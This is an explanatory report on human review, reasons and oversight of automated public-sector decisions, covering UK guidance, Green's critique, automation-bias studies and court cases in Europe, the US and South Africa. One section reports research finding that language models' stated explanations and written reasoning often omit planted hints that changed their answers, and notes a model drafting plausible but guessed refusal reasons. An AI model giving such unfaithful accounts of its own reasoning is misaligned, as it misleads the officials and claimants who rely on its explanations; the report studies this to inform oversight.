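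In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late. If a manager reviews the records and then decides to issue a warning, the manager's involvement is meaningful. A second example, in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, describes a hiring manager who meets this standard for one candidate but not for another. The manager considers the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects someone else with a click because of a low automated score. Public bodies could easily do the same, giving most of their attention to the people they help.

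The draft treats a simple rule that people set in advance, such as a shop's software accepting only certain payment cards, as a decision made by those people rather than by the system. Taken literally, this could exclude a program that stops a benefit after two missed appointments, which could do as much harm as a predictive model. The ICO probably doesn't intend this, since it lists penalties and refusals of benefits among its examples of significant decisions. The criteria also describe the reviewer's position, not the results, so a reviewer could meet all of them and still miss most errors. They don't mention time, although the ICO's audit toolkit, *Human review*, calls for a manageable caseload.

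LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that human review has two roles in UK law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a duty in its own right. The first role creates an awkward incentive, because an agency that adds a meaningful reviewer takes its decisions outside Article 22C, and claimants lose the explanation and human review that the article guarantees. A token reviewer shouldn't have this effect, but claimants can rarely find out how long an official spent on their file. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

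Agencies are still working from the draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and its *Technology* page gives winter 2026 as the date for the final version. In November, the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The Information Commission is now responsible for finishing the guidance. It took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator must also write a statutory code that courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, this code is not expected to take effect before 2027.

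### Two minutes a case

Suppose the benefits agency's software makes 400 recommendations a day, and two officials review them for seven hours each. Between them they have 840 minutes, or about two minutes a case, if they never take a break or phone a claimant. A ten-page file of 3,000 words takes 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The agency would need 12 reviewers to read 400 files of that length a day.

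A reviewer with two minutes can read the software's summary and perhaps glance at one document. They might spot a claimant's age entered as 207, but they wouldn't find a hospital letter that the summary had left out, because they would have no reason to look for it.

An agency that can't afford 12 reviewers could have its two officials review only the refusals. If 60 of the 400 recommendations are refusals, the officials could spend 14 minutes on each. Software alone would then decide the other 340 claims, and the agency would have to provide the Article 22C safeguards for them. This seems a better use of 14 hours than spending two minutes on every claim, since most people whose claims succeed in full have nothing to contest. The agency would still need to sample the approvals to find out how much it was overpaying.

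### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that more time would solve the problem. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human input to be meaningful.

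Green's first premise is that such policies let governments use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees them. The second is that this oversight protects the public only if people can notice mistakes, correct bias and consider whatever the software ignores, as the policies expect. The third is that people can't do these things reliably, and Green defends it for each kind of policy in turn.

Public bodies can easily get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official give token approval. Green thinks giving officials real discretion doesn't help much, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule risk scores, but mostly to detain people who would have been released based on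 their scores.

Policies that require meaningful oversight usually call for explanations, training and attention to all the evidence. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to a machine but doesn't remove it. Officials may also unknowingly give more weight to whatever the algorithm measures. For instance, a judge who sees a score for the risk of reoffending may think more about risk and less about the defendant's circumstances.

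If the three premises are right, requiring a reviewer does harm in two ways. First, it makes faulty systems look safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have passed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence. If it does, it needs to be good enough for that purpose, and a judge's discretion doesn't make it more accurate.

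The requirement also shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would instead require agencies to justify a whole system publicly before they use it.

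Most of the argument depends on the third premise. The survey of 41 documents shows what governments expect of reviewers, but not whether reviewers meet those expectations. Green relies on other research for that, and several of the experiments used members of the public, who had no experience of the work.

### Officials, judges and doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. It has two forms. An official may miss a problem because the software raised no alert, or follow a recommendation despite evidence in the file that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with AI tools, and that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their choices.

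*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a fictional case about renewing teachers' contracts, with a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first experiment had 605 participants and the second 904, all drawn from the public. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in either experiment, so the researchers found no automation bias. But this result only compares responses to the algorithm and the expert, so it doesn't show that people were good at questioning either of them.

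The second experiment also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants did this, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, though the civil servants may also have known which answer would look bad. The case was imaginary and not part of their own work.

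Studies of judges provide evidence from real decisions. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, judges in a trial of one pretrial risk tool followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's age, job, marital status and race all predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice. Selective adherence would produce this pattern, although judges may sometimes have had good reasons that the records don't show. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022), found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information that the algorithm lacked.

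The most encouraging results come from real caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A model gives them a risk score for each report. For a time, a fault caused it to display some wrong scores, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied how the workers responded. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions in the county. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the workers investigated was 9 percentage points. It would have been 20 points if they had always followed the model.

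Green acknowledges the first of these studies but thinks that most evidence supports the opposite conclusion. The findings may differ because the reviewers had different information. The Allegheny workers could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. An official who sees only a score and the data used to calculate it has to guess whether the software has made a mistake.

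The more informative studies of language models so far concern other professions. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to consult or ignore. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, and the others about 85%. Neither group received deliberate errors in the other three cases, so the loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice this difference. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, so ordinary training evidently doesn't fully prevent people from being misled by wrong advice.

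Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 office workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output. The study relies on self-reports, so it can't show how many errors they missed. The finding is a particular concern for officials reviewing AI drafts, because a draft refusal letter includes reasons that a bare risk score lacks, and these can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

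### When review leaves more errors than it removes

One reply to Green is that human review only has to be better than no review. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the software's mistakes but also replaces 1% of its correct recommendations with wrong ones. Whether this reviewer is worth having depends on how often the software is wrong.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Poor software | Good software |
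|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 100 | 10 |
| Mistakes the reviewer corrects | 40 | 4 |
| Mistakes the reviewer adds | 9 | 10 |
| Wrong after review | 69 | 16 |

The same reviewer cuts errors by nearly a third in the first case and increases them by more than half in the second. In general, review reduces errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of mistakes the reviewer corrects and *s* is the share of correct recommendations the reviewer wrongly overrules. As software improves, a reviewer therefore has to be more careful about overruling it.

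Some errors matter more than others. An agency might accept ten mistaken payments to save four people from losing their income, and then review would be worth having even with the good software. Green would answer that an agency should fix or withdraw software that gets 10% of cases wrong. That is reasonable if something better is available, but if officials working alone would get 15% wrong, poor software with an average reviewer is still an improvement.

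There are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. Engin and colleagues want someone answerable for the decision, and a claimant may want to be heard. Green's evidence doesn't refute either reason, but neither supports the claim that reviewers make a faulty system safe.

The claim that reviewers give false reassurance is harder to test. Green shows that governments and suppliers defend algorithms by pointing to human oversight, but they might keep using the algorithms even without that defence. Australia's government removed the human checks from Robodebt and kept running it, so an agency determined to automate might respond to Green's criticism by dismissing the reviewers and keeping the software. Green rejects simply abandoning human oversight.

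### What a low override rate means

An override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. Agencies often cite it because it is easy to calculate, but it is ambiguous. The two offices below have the same rate, assuming neither reviewer overturns a correct recommendation.

| | Good software, careful reviewer | Poor software, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
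| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong ones the reviewer changes | 18 (90%) | 18 (9%) |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Errors that remain | 2 | 182 |

In 2019 the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and couldn't show they had really assessed its output. Their decisions might count as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The second condition is essential because a careful reviewer may routinely agree with recommendations that are correct. If the agency set a minimum override rate of 5%, the careful reviewer in the first office would have to overturn 32 correct recommendations to meet it.

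Public bodies can measure how attentive reviewers are by planting test cases. Airports already do this with software that projects images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. A benefits agency could plant four false recommendations among its 400 each day and have 50 results in less than three weeks. The careful reviewer would catch about 45 of them and the careless one about 4. The errors should resemble real ones, such as a summary that omits a doctor's letter, and the agency must make sure no planted decision reaches a claimant.

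Planted errors should also be rare, because people search less carefully for things they seldom find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A test in which half the cases were wrong would therefore make reviewers look more attentive than they are in their ordinary work. The finding also suggests that reviewers may become worse at catching mistakes as the software makes fewer.

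An agency can measure how often the software is wrong by having officials decide 200 real cases again from scratch, without seeing its recommendations. If those officials were always right, they would disagree with the good software in about 4 cases and with the poor software in about 40. Because officials also make mistakes, two of them should decide each case independently, as in the double-coding of consultation responses, and a more experienced colleague should settle any differences. At 12 minutes a file, the first two readings would take 80 hours.

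The two tests are most useful together. Good results on the planted cases and few disagreements in the blind ones would justify a low override rate. If reviewers miss the planted errors but the blind officials agree with the software, the software is doing well and the reviewers are adding little. Agreement rates are ambiguous in research too. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, used the rate at which participants agreed with the AI as its measure of automation bias. It also measured their accuracy, which an agency can't do if it logs only agreement.

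### Conditions under which review helps

Reviewers are most useful when they have information that the software lacks, as in Allegheny County. At the benefits agency, a reviewer could ring a claimant before stopping her payments. A phone call takes longer than reading a score, but it could reveal that she was in hospital.

Green considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people were less likely to follow wrong advice with this kind of design than with explanations, although participants liked it less. An agency saves no time on cases handled this way, so the method is best kept for refusals and other decisions that could do serious harm.

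Disagreeing with the software also has to be as easy as agreeing. If an official can accept a proposed refusal with one click but needs a written reason and a supervisor's approval to reject it, a busy official will tend to accept. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers know they may override the system and suffer no career penalty for doing so where managers measure throughput. Under the ICO's audit toolkit, organisations should log overrides and the reasons for them. It would be fairer to require a one-sentence reason for every proposed refusal, whether the reviewer accepts or rejects it. The agency could then see what reviewers had considered when they agreed with the software.

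Reviewers also need feedback. An official who never learns which decisions were wrong can't tell a good override from a bad one, and will probably rely on habit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests training on cases that are known to be wrong. The agency could use last month's planted cases, and could also tell officials the results of appeals against decisions they reviewed. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) adds that such results can point to a fault in the system itself, if reviewers regularly change automated decisions that people challenge.

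Some agencies won't be able to give reviewers the time, information and authority they need. They would do better to treat their decisions as solely automated than to employ someone to approve them. In Britain, claimants would then at least have a right to an explanation and to a review by a person who has to look at their case.

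## Reasons, disclosure and the right to challenge

A claimant who asks an official to review an automated refusal will find it hard to argue her case if she knows only that she was refused. Governments tend to promise transparency, but the word covers three different things.

| What the agency provides | Who receives it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system exists and what it is for | The public | Ask questions, campaign or challenge the system as a whole |
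| The reason for one decision | The person affected | Correct a mistake, appeal or accept the result |
| Data, code and records for testing | An auditor, regulator or court | Find out whether the system works as the agency claims |

An agency can do well at giving reasons, disclosing how its software works or handling challenges, and still fail at the others. For example, a council might publish a detailed web page about its benefits software but still send claimants letters that read only "not eligible". Publishing all the code might help an engineer find a fault, but it wouldn't tell a claimant that a hospital letter was missing from her file.

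### What counts as a reason

A legal reason is the ground on which the decision-maker relied. It connects the facts of the case to a rule and an outcome, so that the person affected can dispute the facts or the rule. "You missed appointments on 3 and 10 March without a reasonable excuse" is a reason, and a claimant can answer it with proof that she was in hospital. "Your overall pattern of engagement does not support continued payment" gives her no specific fact to disprove, although it sounds more considered.

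Countries differ on when officials must give reasons for their decisions. South Africa's constitution gives people a right to written reasons when an administrative decision has harmed their rights. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them, and courts often do too as a matter of fairness.

Courts are wary of reasons given only after a decision is challenged. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), the council refused to house a family who had left Greece, writing that it was not satisfied that relatives had harassed them there. Once the case reached court, the official responsible said instead that the family could reasonably have stayed in their home even if their account was true. The Court of Appeal would not let the council replace its original reason with this one. The new reason might have been sound, but the family had gone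 to court to challenge the original.

With a language model, an agency can make the same swap without noticing. Suppose a predictive model gives a claim a low score, an official accepts it, and a language model then drafts the refusal letter. The language model has the file and the outcome but no record of why the score was low, so it will write a plausible explanation that is only a guess. Something similar happened with the American humanities grants, where the agency's own chair didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. It is safer for the official to record the reason first and leave only the wording to the software.

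### Whether a model's explanation is faithful

Even when the same model makes a recommendation and explains it, the explanation may not describe what actually produced the recommendation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does. They test for this by planting a known influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. In one test, the researchers put worked examples before multiple-choice questions and made the right answer to every example A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, and planted influences of this kind cut their accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that had followed the planted influence. Only one mentioned it, and the rest justified the answer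 on its supposed merits.

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out information that changed the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option, and picked out the cases where the hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared in the written reasoning in 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a reviewer can't infer from its length that it is complete.

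Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting hints. They asked pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place lies south of another and then the reverse, and counted how often a model argued for the same answer to both. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, a small model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Better models evidently contradict themselves much less. But in the test with planted hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet omitted the hint three times out of four, so a model's explanations can be consistent and still leave out something that affected its answer. Agencies can now buy newer models, whose rates may well be lower, so an agency would have to test the model it uses.

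People don't reliably know the reasons for their own decisions either. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed some of them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice, and readily explained a choice they hadn't made. Courts deal with this problem by holding officials to the reason they gave, and can set a decision aside if that reason is bad, whatever the official was really thinking.

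An agency could test whether a model's stated reasons affected its recommendation. Suppose a model recommends stopping a woman's payments and cites two missed appointments. The agency deletes the appointments from a copy of her file and runs the model on the copy 50 times, because its answers may vary. If the model recommends stopping the payments as often as it did with the original file, the appointments probably didn't affect the recommendation. The test can mislead when either of two grounds would have been enough, because removing one leaves the other. A rule-based system doesn't need this test, because it can print the rule that the claim failed.

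### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union made clear that European law requires an explanation to match the process that produced the decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk.

CK asked for an explanation, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to provide one. The company argued in court that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret, but it lost in October 2019. It gave her nothing further, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already met its obligation. CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

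The company's explanation was clear but apparently wrong. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that showed very good credit. But the assessment that lost her the contract had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month, so the explanation seems to have described a different calculation.

The judges held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. If the real assessment differed from the score CK received, the company had to explain the difference. Sending her an algorithm or a description of every step would not satisfy the law, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The judges suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

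This kind of explanation is useful, but it lets the organisation choose which factors to mention. Suppose an agency approves applicants with 60 points, and a woman has 55. She would have passed if she had lived at her address three years longer (5 points), had no old debt (10 points) or been over 25 (15 points). If the agency mentioned only the address, its explanation would be true but would conceal the role of her age, which might be an unlawful factor. The agency should disclose every factor that could have changed the result by itself.

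An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's explanation. The EU Court of Justice was more cautious. It ruled that if a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled that Austria could not keep a law that generally refused access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

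The arrangement is sensible, because CK needs to understand the decision while somebody with more expertise can check the arithmetic. But the right depends on the decision counting as automated under Article 22, so adding a token human reviewer could put it in doubt. The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation. The process was also slow, with more than five years between CK's first victory and the ruling, which is too long for someone who has lost her benefits.

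### The Houston teachers' scores

An American court dealt with secrecy differently. In 2011 the Houston school district licensed software from a private company, the SAS Institute, to rate teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with the state average, according to Courthouse News. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores, and Education Week (2017) reported that neither they nor the district could see how the company calculated the scores.

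The teachers' union sued in 2014. Under the US Constitution, a public body may not deprive people of property, which can include a secure public job, without due process. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the due process claim to go to trial. A score might be wrong because of a typing error or a fault in the code, and a teacher had no meaningful way to find out. The teachers' expert had limited access to the system and still could not reproduce the scores.

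Correcting an error was also difficult, and a teacher who found one might have to accept the wrong score. The district had told teachers that it could not change one teacher's score without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might alter their colleagues' scores as well.

Smith rejected the teachers' broader argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all. The Constitution allows fairly crude measures, so the case depended on whether anyone could check the scores, and he never decided how accurate they were. He also thought the company could keep its algorithms secret. In his view, if a public body bases dismissals on secret algorithms that don't allow due process, the remedy is to end the policy. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

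The opinion came from a single trial judge, so it doesn't bind other courts, and it helps only people with a legally protected interest in what they stand to lose. But under it, the body that chose the software bears the consequences of the software's secrecy. In the European case, by contrast, a court examines the secret and the system can stay in use. A council could avoid both outcomes by signing only contracts that let its auditors, and any court, recalculate a result.

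### What public registers disclose

CK and the Houston teachers knew that a computer had scored them, but many people don't know when this happens to them. In October 2025 the OAIC searched the websites of 23 Australian agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, to see whether an ordinary person could find out if the agencies were using that authority.

Four agencies (17%) disclosed that they used automated decision-making, but they weren't clear about how they used it. Nine others mentioned the subject without confirming any use, and ten didn't mention it. None of the agencies had published a policy on it.

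The other 19 agencies were not necessarily hiding something, because an agency may have the authority to automate and never use it, and the regulator didn't ask whether they did. It found outside evidence of use, such as press reports, at two of them. Four of the six known or likely users had therefore disclosed it, a much higher rate than the 17% for all 23 agencies. The public could not tell whether the remaining 17 used automation. The new privacy rules that start on 10 December should make this clear for agencies whose programs use personal information in significant decisions.

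Canada has gone further by publishing a national register. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in the first version, released in November 2025. Each entry includes details such as the system's purpose, developer, data sources and main users. The researchers found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, and that the entries seldom recorded how much judgement staff exercised, what training they needed or how they handled uncertain results. They call this "visibility without contestability".

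The criticism is partly unfair, since a list of systems can't be expected to explain individual decisions. The researchers also studied only the entries, not the systems, so an agency may have good procedures that the register omits. But their point about human judgement matters. If a language model summarises claimants' files for officials, "internal use" is an accurate label, but the summary can still lead to someone losing her benefits. To address this, each register entry could state which decisions the output feeds into and how a person can challenge them.

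In the UK, central government bodies must publish algorithmic transparency records, which describe how and why they use particular tools. There were 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The highest count since then is 136 records from 73 public bodies, in Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an undated compilation made outside government. An early 2026 account, *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, gives 125.

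The same account reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified as of March that year. This is progress, but the records did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, and a tool that a department failed to identify would not show up as missing. An auditor could look for gaps by comparing the records with software contracts.

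The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that officials analysed in March 2026 how well the records improve public understanding and trust. A more demanding test of whether anyone benefits from them would be to give 50 people the record for a tool that had helped to decide their claims, and ask them what the tool did and how they would object.

### Canadian visa applicants

Canada's visa system shows that official documents may do little to help the people they concern. The immigration department uses a program to sort applications for temporary visas by risk, which affects how officers handle them. The department has published an impact assessment of the program and a review by the National Research Council. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with what applicants wrote to each other on Reddit.

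The study found three mismatches between the documents and applicants' experience. The documents describe the system as transparent, but applicants couldn't tell how it applied to them and tried to work out the criteria from other people's results. The documents also present one procedure for everyone, although an applicant's experience depends heavily on nationality and on where they apply from. Finally, the assessment gives little weight to waiting, which can do harm that a later approval wouldn't undo, such as causing someone to miss a sister's wedding.

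Applicants who post on Reddit are probably more anxious or dissatisfied than applicants in general, and their posts can't show what the program did in any one case. Some may blame an algorithm for an officer's decision. Their guesswork is still informative, because people given a clear reason for a refusal would have less need to compare their cases with strangers.

Another tool, Chinook, adds to the confusion. Officers have used it since 2018 to condense application files into a simpler view. Immigration lawyers complained of generic refusals that didn't address the evidence. The department replied that Chinook is based on Excel, isn't AI and makes no decisions. Even if this is true, it doesn't answer the complaint, because an applicant who sent 30 pages of bank statements wants to know whether anyone considered them.

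### South Africa's distress grant

In South Africa, people rejected for the Social Relief of Distress grant could learn the reason and still have no way to answer it. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for adults left without support by the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with less than R624 a month. Since April 2022 they have had to apply online. Software compares each application with government databases, such as tax and unemployment insurance records, and checks the applicant's bank account every month.

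Both checks rely on records that can misrepresent an applicant's circumstances. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) gives the example of an unemployed person whose relatives send money for an aunt's funeral. The person spends it on the funeral, but the software treats it as income and rejects the application. The databases had caused problems from the start. According to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*, 2.1 million of the first 3.3 million rejections were of people who appeared in the unemployment insurance records, and the grants agency later admitted that up to 85% of these, or almost 1.8 million, might be wrong.

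Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, went to court. The High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) records that approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the rules changed in April 2022. Applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the share approved stayed at about 69%. Most of the drop in approvals came from people who never applied under the new rules, rather than from the software rejecting a larger share of applicants. Everyone had to apply again, and could do so only online. The income limit also fell, from R595 to R350, and a settlement later raised it to R624.

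Judge Leonard Twala ruled for the campaigners on almost every point in January 2025. He held that:

- people must be able to apply at the agency's offices as well as online;
- "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money that the person has a legal right to receive, so a gift for a funeral counts as neither;
- the rules authorising the database and bank checks were unconstitutional;
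- people must be able to submit new evidence when they appeal.

The application form had no place to upload an explanation, and the appeal rules barred any evidence that the applicant hadn't already provided. Someone with funeral money in the bank could therefore never explain it. The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow. It also expected applicants themselves to get mistakes in its databases corrected, which Twala called absurd.

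He accepted that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud, and he saw nothing wrong with asking applicants how they supported themselves. But he concluded that the government had kept the bank check to cut the number of recipients and save money. According to allAfrica, the department had itself said that it introduced the test to stay within its budget. If a government can't afford a grant for everyone who qualifies, it can lower the income limit openly and defend that in parliament, rather than save money through a check that excludes eligible people without an announced cut.

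The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The campaigners' counsel told the judges that there were a million appeals a month against rejections and that 99% failed, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. He added that as many as 33% of applicants might be wrongly excluded. These figures come from one side of the case, and the 99% is weak evidence about the original decisions because an appeal that repeats the same check on the same data will nearly always give the same answer.

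The government's lawyers argued that rejected applicants do receive a reason and can have their records corrected. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, they warned that bringing people into a process that covers 15 million would cause "administrative paralysis". The campaigners replied that only the minority who can't apply online would need an office.

Hearing new evidence would be the more expensive reform. If officials spent ten minutes on each of a million appeals a month, the agency would need about 1,100 full-time staff. That is a lot of people, but the grant pays out roughly R35 billion a year, and there should be fewer appeals if the software stopped counting gifts as income. It would cost less to let applicants label a deposit as a loan or funeral money on a form and have officials check a sample of the answers.

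The judges had still not ruled when the social development department later briefed a parliamentary committee on its plans for permanent income support, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. About 8 million people receive the grant. The Global Center on AI Governance, a friend of the court, asked the judges to require "individualised, intelligible reasons" for automated decisions about survival support. If the judges agree, the ruling could affect much more than this grant.

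### Does disclosure help people cheat?

Agencies often object that people will exploit whatever they learn about a system. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* accepts that bodies may need to withhold information that would allow "gaming".

The objection is persuasive for rules about whom to investigate. If an agency checks every claim above £1,000 and publishes that threshold, it can expect many claims just below it. The agency could reduce the problem by also checking some smaller claims at random, but it would still have good reason to keep the threshold secret.

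The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules on who qualifies. The R624 limit was in published regulations, and an applicant who knows that the software counts every deposit might ask her relatives to pay the undertaker directly. She would be just as poor and just as entitled to the grant, even if an official called this gaming. Under Australia's freedom of information law, an agency that fails to publish a rule may not use it against someone who could lawfully have avoided the harm by knowing about it.

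Giving a person the reason for one decision reveals less than publishing the rule, but people can pool the reasons they receive. Fraudsters could collect 200 refusal letters and look for patterns, much as visa applicants do on Reddit. An agency might therefore tell a claimant which fact counted against her, such as a bank deposit, without revealing how many points it was worth. She needs to know that the deposit counted against her so she can explain it, but she usually doesn't need to know its exact weight.

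A regulator or court can test a system confidentially without revealing anything to fraudsters, so the fear of cheating is no reason to refuse such testing. It is most necessary when the public can see very little of how the system works. If DWP keeps some of its criteria for selecting Universal Credit claims secret, someone outside the department should be able to see them and the results for each group of claimants.

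An agency could also measure the risk of disclosure by publishing one of its criteria in half the country, keeping it secret in the other half and comparing random samples of claims from both a year later. Fraud might rise where people knew the criterion, but honest mistakes might fall because claimants would know what to declare. The agency could then see which effect was larger.

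## Checks on the whole system before and after it is used

An appeal corrects one decision at a time. If a program underpays everyone who earns a weekly wage, the first 20 appeals may go to 20 different officials, who may each treat the case as an isolated mistake. Institutional oversight means checks on the system as a whole, such as justifying it beforehand, testing it, monitoring its results and auditing it. These checks can reveal a fault before it harms anyone, and also protect people who never appeal.

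### Green's two stages

Green doubts that human reviewers can make a bad algorithm safe and would rely mainly on institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to publish a written justification, backed by evidence. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it.

The agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable. Green would ban police use of facial recognition, for example, however accurate it became. For other uses, the agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm counts as trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests on the intended task and outsiders can examine its code and training data, whether or not officials trust it.

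| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is less trustworthy | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| Algorithm is more trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm helping where research shows a benefit |

If officials and the algorithm will work together, the agency also needs evidence that this improves decisions. Green suggests starting with quick experiments on members of the public, then testing officials who do the job, and continuing to monitor them after launch. When Green wrote in 2022, no policy required such tests in advance.

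For the approval stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have had to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's consent. US federal agencies already publish proposed regulations, invite comments and respond to them, and Green would extend this procedure to algorithms.

The proposal would make it harder for an agency's leaders to blame a junior official for a system the leaders chose. Green's assumption that algorithms follow predetermined rules, and so can't exercise discretion, is now dated because a language model can take account of facts that no rule mentions. The right-hand column of the table is therefore more open to argument than it was in 2022, though an agency would still need evidence that the model uses discretion well.

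### Cost, delay and box-ticking

Experiments and public meetings cost money, and a small council may have no staff who can run a trial. Green partly answers this objection by limiting the procedure to high-stakes decisions, so a council wouldn't need a public vote on software that forecasts icy roads. Councils that buy the same product could also share the work, with one testing it thoroughly and the others checking that it works on their own records.

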